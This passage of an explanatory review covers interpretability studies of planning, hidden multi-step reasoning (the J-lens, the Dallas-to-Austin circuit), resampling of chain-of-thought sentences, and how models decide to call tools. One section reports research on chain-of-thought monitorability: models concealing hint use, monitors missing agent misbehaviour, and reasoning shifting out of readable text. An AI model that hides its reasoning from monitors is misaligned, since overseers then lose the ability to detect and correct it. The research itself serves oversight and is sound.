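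Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. After part of the reasoning from another decision was swapped in, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-choice move changed the model's preference every time its confidence was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when it was 95% or higher. A neutral sentence rarely had any effect.

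These edits targeted the agent's move rather than its internal map, and neither study got the agent to go to a different cell by moving the goal in that map.

### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

The causal evidence is much stronger for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. The network learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of what its moves do. Each layer's internal state has the same 8×8 layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square.

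A linear probe predicted, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave the square. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, which gave the network more time to compute.

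The researchers then rewrote the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route and normally took the short one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% with random vectors. A similar edit made it push a box the long way round in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% with random vectors. In the published examples, the researchers marked only the beginning of the new route, and the network filled in the rest.

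In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same type builds such plans. The network's internal state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as "path channels" that hold planned movements. One of these, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

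The weights between the channels show how a plan grows:

- If a channel marks a push to the right, its connections activate the next square to the right. Similar connections extend paths backwards from the targets, so the two ends can meet.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. A different route can then take over.
- If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. After the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

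The researchers trained the network on 10×10 boards, then used this account to get it to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. This is a traced path, and it is more general than an attribution graph because the same weights apply to every board. It is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

The Sokoban work also suggests why steering with probe vectors may fail in language models. Earlier probes for the agent's movement relied partly on channels that correlate with the plan but do not drive it. Editing along those probe directions produced the chosen move 21% of the time, while editing the agent-movement channels directly did so 53% of the time.

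### Looking ahead in chess

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found look-ahead in the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer, the same general type of network as a language model, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The full engine searches through many continuations, but the researchers used only the network, which chooses a move in one forward pass.

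In one of their puzzles, White puts a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. To test whether the network takes that later move into account, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination (h4 in this puzzle) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of 0.55.

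One attention head often moved information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Zeroing that entry in its attention pattern lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

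The researchers selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers alternative lines. But look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override it.

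### Blocks, board games and written search

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find look-ahead in language models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to fill in the missing words of plans for rearranging coloured blocks, and analysed 400 six-step puzzles that the models had solved. A linear probe on Llama-2's activations at the first step predicted the answer to the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, and predicted the answers to nearer steps more accurately.

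The prompt includes the desired final arrangement, though, which can determine the last step or narrow it down, so the probe may not be reading a plan. Men and colleagues also hid all the earlier steps from the model's attention and then revealed them one at a time. Revealing step two raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence of look-ahead. But even without look-ahead, the model has to read earlier steps to track where the blocks are, so the result does not show that a plan for step six already existed at step two.

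More recent work offers little evidence of longer internal plans. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. In the best model, training made the stage of the game much more prominent in the middle-layer activations, but strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained far less prominent. This measure detects what dominates the activations, so the models could still represent strategy less prominently. As in the grid studies, information that a probe could read did not govern the models' actions. Probes perfectly separated legal boards from impossible ones, yet the models responded to both with ordinary moves.

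Larger models can write out their searches. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of a set of mazes presented as images. The models in that study turned the image into a text grid, then tried paths one by one, using thousands of reasoning tokens. Even a written search may not determine which move a model chooses. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models write out deep search trees, but shallow search best explains the moves they choose.

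### Which findings carry over to language models?

Researchers can decode a rough map and some information about the next few actions from general-purpose language models, although less accurately than from networks that play Sokoban or chess.

The closest match for the causal results is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that researchers decoded the board from the model's activations and edited that representation, after which the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This intervention is evidence that the model holds a map of the board, but predicting legal moves doesn't require a plan, and the model never learned ordinary language.

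None of the language-model studies here redirected a whole route by editing the internal representation of a few squares, as Bush and colleagues did. None found an attention head through which a later action influences the current one, or traced how a plan of several actions forms. The interventions on planned rhymes come closest, but they concern single words.

Differences between the systems may account for part of this difference in results. The Sokoban network carries a board-shaped state from move to move and cannot write anything down. GPT-OSS-20B receives the whole grid again at every step and reasons in text. Editing that text changed its moves far more reliably than editing its activations. Such an agent may keep most of a long plan in its written reasoning and work out only the next part in each forward pass.

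## Where do the steps of multi-step reasoning take place?

A language model can work out an intermediate step within a forward pass, or write it down and read it back. Only the written steps appear in an agent's log, and the model may not depend on them.

Silent and written reasoning also differ in how long a chain of steps can get. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Attention lets a later position use what the model computed at an earlier one, but only if that computation finished in a lower layer, so each silent step uses up some of the layers. A written token enters at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again to continue the chain. A standard model must therefore write out intermediate steps when a chain is too long for its layers.

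### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example of a model reasoning through several steps without writing them out comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital, as a person would, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

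The attribution graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". On the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which favour naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then jointly promote "Austin". The shorter route runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku output words that were not capitals.

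The researchers then swapped the hidden step. They found the features for California in a second graph, made from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. For some swaps to places other than US states, they had to activate the new features more strongly.

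The researchers traced this path, but part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. They held activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, which forces some of the direct effects there to match the graph. The final answer isn't forced in this way, so "Sacramento" is better evidence than the changes in the features. Lindsey and colleagues also selected this example from their successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas circuit therefore shows that Haiku can reason in two steps without writing them out, but not how often it does.

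### How the Jacobian lens works

A graph takes a lot of work and explains one prompt. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper way to find hidden steps, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It translates an activation into the words that the activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute one matrix:

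J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

Here h_(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that each give the change in one number of the final vector per small change in one number of the earlier vector. E is the average over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text.

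To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the output matrix that produces the logits. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout. The formula becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

The method works because it averages the derivative over many contexts, which leaves mostly the model's general disposition to produce a word. On a single prompt, the derivative also reflects whatever the model is using the corresponding concept for at the moment. When the researchers added the "lightning" direction to a user's message, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention lightning until the conversation reached the point where it had to report an injected thought.

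Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Typically about 25 of these are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from so few J-lens vectors, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In Sonnet 4.5, readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, show relevant concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and show the next token after that.

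Arithmetic shows the sequence of steps most clearly. Opus 4.5, a larger model, correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last token, 21 first ranked top in the readout about 71% of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked top only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths matter for the calculation. At that pace, the model could fit in only a few more steps before it has to answer.

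A model can also carry out silent steps while writing unrelated text. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readout showed the intermediate result, "nine", and then, in later layers, the answer, "seven".

### Swapping a hidden step

A readout is the weakest grade of evidence, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed what they had read. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout. The researchers exchanged it for "ant" at every position:

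h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the J-lens vectors for the two words, c contains the activation's coordinates along them, and σ swaps the coordinates. For example, if c were (5, 1), it would become (1, 5). The rest of the activation stays unchanged, which makes the swap much more specific than ordinary patching. The swap changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step questions, swapping the hidden step for a random replacement from the same category changed the answer to match in 54% of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", the two swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

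The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each hidden step, they built a second vector without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split this vector into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. They then tested each part on 90 questions.

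| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore passes through the J-space as well. This intervention evidence is strong and covers many more prompts than the Dallas circuit does. However, the swap does not show which heads and feed-forward layers wrote "spider" or which ones turned it into a number, so the path remains untraced.

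The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the correct new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. They failed mostly where the original concept was already weak in the lens. They worked least often for number words, either because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space or because its representation of them doesn't align with the number tokens.

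The same thing happened with a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, as backward planning requires, but this is only one couplet.

### What survives without the J-space

To test how much depends on these representations, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They excluded the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention wouldn't just stop the model from outputting an answer it had already reached.

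Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all the two-step questions right, but its accuracy dropped to near zero under the heaviest of three ablation settings. The ablation disturbed next-token predictions on ordinary text much less, and the model stayed fluent. The predictions that did change often depended on an unstated inference, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

Results on other tasks divide less neatly than "reasoning fails, recall survives". Sonnet kept scores at or near its normal level on:

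- judging sentiment and grammar
- finding an answer in a passage
- multiple-choice knowledge questions

It scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summaries, translation, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That fits the multiple-choice results, but the trivia scores suggest that recall gets worse when the model has to supply the answer itself.

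A further experiment shows that the model can use the same information inside and outside the J-space. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its own lines at about the right width. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties had no effect. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the swap changed this to "65". When asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it. Similarly, a swap from Spanish to French changed the model's answer to "What language is this?" and its choice of a famous author, but it kept writing fluent Spanish.

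A model can use a piece of information in a practised skill without making it available for new operations. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they haven't found what brings a concept into it.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

The "global workspace" of the title comes from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the parallel with language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

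They find several close similarities. The J-space has limited capacity, many parts of the model read from it and write to it, and flexible tasks depend on it more than routine ones. At their suggestion, the Anthropic team tested sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model when several words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

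The differences between the brain and a transformer bear on where reasoning takes place. Dehaene and Naccache point out that brain activity circulates in loops, which can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once. Its layers can stand in for successive moments, though, and it creates a kind of loop by writing tokens that it then reads. In their theory, the brain's workspace also has dedicated cells with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry the model's other information. The J-space has about 25 active words, but many of them are aspects of the same idea, and later analyses put the number of separate ideas at about six across all layers. Human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four items.

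In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, which neuroscientists call ignition. Dehaene and Naccache objected that a first draft of the paper had not shown this in the model. The Anthropic team then gave the model blends of two country names as input. Activations in the early layers varied with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they settled on one country or the other. The two neuroscientists treat this as a similarity between the model and the brain, though the limits of the system are still unclear.

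### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a more diffuse concept may not appear at all. Their appendix offers a partial extension to phrases. The readout is also an unordered list, so it might include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and the noise in the early layers may come from the lens rather than the model.

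Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the same collection of commentaries that the core claims replicated outside Anthropic's models, on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less sure of the more detailed claims about its structure. He expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses, but to produce many false positives.

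Nanda also gives an example in which some of the steps take place before the last token. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model combines the two parts of the name at the token "Jordan". Its feed-forward layers then look up facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, even though the word "sport" comes later in the text. A later position retrieves the sport. Basketball does little to help predict the word right after "Jordan", so this lookup is also an example of the pre-caching that Wu, Morris and Levine described.

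Barez and colleagues regard interventions as an advantage of the J-lens over the logit lens, which they describe as mainly a decoding tool. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that used directions found with the logit lens to change models' answers to two-step questions.

### Which written sentences determine the answer?

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, seems much easier to study because anyone can read it. But a trace may contain hundreds of sentences, and a reader can't tell from the words alone which ones the answer depends on. Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences with an outsized influence on the final answer or on the reasoning that follows. One of their methods is resampling:

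1. Cut a finished trace just before the sentence under test.
2. Let the model continue from the cut many times, each time writing a new sentence in that place and carrying on to a final answer.
3. Discard continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, because they have not really removed it.
4. Restore the original sentence and let the model continue from there many times too.
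5. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

Suppose a model is adding the numbers from 1 to 40 and writes, "I can pair the first number with the last." Suppose also that 90 of 100 continuations reach the correct answer, 820, when they keep this sentence, and 60 of 100 do when they replace it with something different. With these invented figures, keeping the sentence raises the model's chance of success by 30 percentage points. If both figures were 90, keeping it would make no difference to the model's chance of success.

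Earlier researchers usually interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, much as Okcu and colleagues did with the agent on the text grid. This method underrates sentences like the one about pairing. That sentence contains no result, so an answer forced right after it may be no better than one forced right before it. Its effect comes from the calculation it leads the model to write next, which resampling allows.

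A low score is harder to interpret because the model may have relied on a sentence in the original trace but be able to reach the same answer another way, just as a circuit can have a backup. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A model that corrects its own mistakes could also hide a sentence's influence, but they did not formally study such corrections.

The researchers also looked inside the model and found that a few attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a handful of earlier sentences instead of spreading their attention over the whole trace. They also blocked the model's attention to a chosen sentence and checked what changed later. The three methods agreed to a surprising degree, although both internal ones have weaknesses. Attention from receiver heads depends partly on a sentence's position in the trace, and blocking attention puts the model in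 a state that did not occur in training.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the receiver-head method to traces from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Many of the sentences the method selected were about planning or self-reflection and added no facts or calculations. That fits the pairing example, but the method selects sentences using attention, which doesn't show whether the answer depended on them.

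In a long agent run, these sentences are a natural place to look first. A small edit to one of them might also change everything that follows.

### Are the written steps the ones the model uses?

Resampling shows whether a sentence affects the answer, but not whether the model uses it the way a reader would assume. A model might write "so the total is 42" and use the 42, or it might already have worked out the final answer and be writing the steps without using them.

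The suppression experiments offer some evidence that written steps can contribute to a model's reasoning. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's J-space hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the text holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise hold. In the grid studies, too, the map in the activations became harder to decode as the model reasoned in writing.

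Models seem to have to write more when a task is harder. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* (Dhoot) reports replicating a "necessity effect" in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When they had to compute something to use a hint, the computation appeared in their written reasoning. A hint that takes little computation to use can therefore influence an answer without appearing in the text, but a long calculation has to be written out, as the limit on layers would lead one to expect.

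*Monitoring Monitorability*, an evaluation of how well overseers can detect an agent's misbehaviour, found that longer chains of thought are typically more informative. Monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those with access only to the actions, but they still missed some misbehaviour.

Training can strengthen the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning has higher mutual information with its output. This stage improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. In models whose reasoning had not been altered, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. As in the studies of planning, mutual information shows only a correlation.

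### More of the reasoning goes unwritten

Many researchers warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable reasoning, though useful for oversight, might be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's training choices affect what a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. Models can solve more this way as their base models get better at predicting text (that is, as perplexity falls). Better prediction is the main aim of pretraining, so ordinary progress moves more of the reasoning out of the written text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can instead increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains.

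The OpenAI researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps when given the chance. But they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening.

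Some new architectures also relax the limit set by the number of layers. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, which allows a longer chain of reasoning steps without extra text. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer and argues that such designs add to the effect of lower perplexity.

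When a task needs a long calculation, an analyst can still start with the text and use resampling to find the sentences that matter. Much of an agent's run, though, consists of short decisions, such as which file to open next. These need no long calculation, so their steps are more likely to be in the middle layers, where the analyst has to check the positions at which the model read the relevant facts as well as the last token. A clean readout from the J-lens would not rule out a hidden step, because practised skills can bypass the J-space. In a looped model, the analyst would probably also need a separate reading for each pass through the repeated layers, because the same layer can hold a different intermediate result each time.

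## How does a model decide whether to call a tool?

An agent repeatedly has to choose between calling a tool and answering in text. In Qwen3, the first token of the response usually reveals the choice. Gong and colleagues have made the most detailed study of what produces that token. They found a single direction in the activations that controls the choice and traced part of the computation around it. Other groups have studied whether a model's activations show that it needs a tool, even if it then fails to call one.

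### Changing one verb

Circuit analysis usually compares two prompts that differ in one respect, and earlier studies mostly used prompts of 10 to 30 tokens. An agent's prompt has several hundred tokens or more, and its role instructions, tool descriptions, call-formatting template and user request could all influence whether the model calls a tool. Replacing one request with another changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in the activations.

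Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by using the pairs of coding requests described earlier, which differ only in the verb and share the same task, scaffold and single file-writing tool. Five of the verbs are for acting on a function (add, build, complete, save, write) and five are for analysing one (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They used 300 pairs to develop their analysis of Qwen3-8B and kept 200 for testing. They turned off the model's written reasoning, so that it had to choose immediately after reading the prompt.

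They kept only pairs in which the model called the tool for the action verb and answered in text for the analysis verb, so the clean split between the two groups is a result of selection. The split also depends on the tool. "Review" led to a call in 4% of requests when the tool wrote files, but in 100% when the tool submitted reviews. The model seems to respond to how well the request matches what the tool can do, not just to a fixed list of action words.

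### From the verb to layer 24

To find where the verb takes effect, the researchers patched activations from the action prompts into the analysis prompts, one layer and position at a time. At higher layers, the position where patching had an effect shifted from the verb to the last position of the prompt. At layer 24, patching the last position made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt.

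Such a patch is bound to work in the final layers, but patching at layer 24 is more informative because a third of the model's 36 layers remain and the logit lens shows no clear preference for calling a tool until layer 27. A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request as early as layer 1, long before the model had used that difference to decide whether to call a tool.

The researchers then averaged the difference between the two activations over the 300 pairs:

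μ = average of (h_action − h_analysis)

Here h is the residual stream at the last position in layer 24. Adding μ to h on analysis prompts, or subtracting it on action prompts, reversed the model's choice on every held-out prompt. The table shows the average logit of the token that opens a tool call.

| Prompt | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis verb, μ added | 25.11 | 32.50 | +7.39 |
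| Action verb, μ subtracted | 32.28 | 24.80 | −7.48 |

Changing the verb itself makes a difference of 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17. Dividing each change by this gap gives the two published scores:

sufficiency = 7.39 / 7.17 ≈ 1.03

necessity = 7.48 / 7.17 ≈ 1.04

A score of 0 means the vector has no effect on the logit, and a score of 1 means it has as much effect as changing the verb. Both scores are slightly above 1.

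The scores measure less than their names suggest. Adding μ gives the analysis activations the same average as the action activations, and patching had already shown that changing these activations changes the choice. A score near 1 mainly adds that the average shift is enough and that prompt-specific details matter little. The necessity score shows that shifting the activation in the opposite direction stops the call, but not that the model has no other way to produce one.

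The direction of the vector matters. In a separate test at layer 24, the fitted vector induced calls on every analysis prompt and stopped every call on action prompts, while a random vector of the same length induced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts and stopped 2.3% of calls on action prompts.

### A default that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold biases the model towards calling a tool by default, and that analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppress this bias. In their account, "write" does little to trigger the call itself.

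They removed parts of the scaffold and measured the probability of a call. Neutral requests used verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool description | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Without the format template | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The format template makes the model call the tool by default, and the tool description makes it more sensitive to the content of the request. Part of the template's effect may be copying, because the template contains the token that opens a call. The default also depends on there being a task. Even with the full scaffold in place, the model never called the tool in response to an empty message, a greeting or an unrelated question.

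The difference between the two kinds of request grows fastest in layers 20 to 23, where feed-forward layers contribute 78% of it and attention heads 22%. The researchers used transcoders to split the feed-forward contribution into features and scored each one:

κ = (a_action − a_analysis) × (w · μ̂)

The first factor is the feature's activation on action prompts minus its activation on analysis prompts. The second is the component of its output w along μ̂, which is μ scaled to length 1. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on action prompts and 5 on analysis prompts, and its output has a component of −0.5 along μ̂. Its score is (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = 2. The score is positive because the feature widens the gap between the two kinds of prompt by pushing analysis prompts away from a call.

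Features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much in total as features more active on action prompts. One of the analysis features, in layer 23, promotes words such as "nowhere", "none" and "neither", and is most active on requests to discuss or explore.

Comparing two prompts alone cannot show whether one suppresses tool calls or the other promotes them. The model treats neutral requests much more like action requests than analysis requests, which suggests that analysis requests suppress calls. The researchers also zeroed the outputs of the five strongest suppressing features, which raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3% to 25.5%. Zeroing random suppressing features from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that suppression occurs, but zeroing the five features closed only 9% of the gap along μ̂, so most of the effect must come from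 elsewhere.

### Turning the state into a token

Three attention heads after layer 24, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, promote the opening token. On action prompts, they attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions. When the researchers added μ on analysis prompts, the contribution of the strongest head rose from 11.1 to 24.4, close to its normal 24.6 on action prompts.

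A feature in the feed-forward part of layer 34, which responds to the boundaries of tool descriptions, then helps produce the token. Setting this feature to its value on action prompts made the model call the tool on 37% of analysis prompts, compared with 41% for patching the whole feed-forward part and 6.5% for a control feature.

The route through the attention heads is less clear. Patching the strongest of the three heads alone reversed only 4.9% of the choices, and patching the other head in layer 33 reversed none. Patching a head in layer 25 that contributes almost nothing directly to the token reversed 36.9%. This head must work through later components, but the researchers have not traced that path.

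### From coding prompts to real runs

The vector came from short coding prompts with one tool. Gong and colleagues then tested it on web search, database queries and email, rescaling its length for each tool. Unlike a random vector, which had no effect, it induced and suppressed calls in every case. It also stopped 93% of calls on requests that contain no instruction, such as questions that begin "Is it true that".

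The hardest test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The prompts contained 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it induced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have written text. The corresponding rates for random vectors were 1.5% and 0%. The vector therefore affects tool calls in realistic conversations, but Qwen3-8B still made most of its calls after the vector was subtracted.

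The researchers repeated the analysis in six other models, fitting a new vector for each.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity | Calls suppressed in τ²-Bench | Calls induced in τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 91.3% | 69.0% |
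| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Suppressing features outweighed promoting ones in all seven models, so the general account holds up well. But high scores on the matched pairs do not predict success in real runs. Qwen3-8B, for example, has the best scores but the weakest suppression. The vector for Qwen3.5-4B rarely induced a call on τ²-Bench, even though it was derived from τ²-Bench conversations.

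Some controls also gave less clear results in other models. On the requests without an instruction, a random vector at 1.5 times the usual strength suppressed 74% of calls in Qwen3.5-9B, so success on that test is weak evidence about that model's fitted vector. All these tests stop at the first token, so they don't show whether the induced calls were valid or useful.

### Needing a tool and calling one

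The vector concerns what the model is about to do, not whether a tool call would be a good idea. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for that second kind of information in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They counted a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted this need with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96.

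The models made poor use of this information. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool sometimes made things worse, because the Llama models described calls without producing valid ones. Using the probe to choose the first sentence of the response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool," worked better. It cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

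"Already know" probably overstates what a successful probe shows. The hard tasks contained trillion-scale sums or invented facts, which a probe could learn to recognise from the text. The probe also worked within each difficulty level, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, but it may still have relied on the type of task.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this doubt. It uses a stricter definition, under which a model needs a tool unless it answers correctly in all ten attempts without one. The paper's probes worked well for arithmetic, where longer sums look harder, but noticeably less well for factual questions, where the wording gives little indication of difficulty.

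By this definition, Qwen3-8B made the wrong choice on 41.7% of the arithmetic problems and 31.1% of the factual questions. Its errors on arithmetic were mostly unnecessary calculator calls, while on factual questions it more often failed to search when it needed to. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. At the last token, in the late layers, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. In most of the errors, the first probe correctly predicted whether the model needed a tool, but the model did the opposite.

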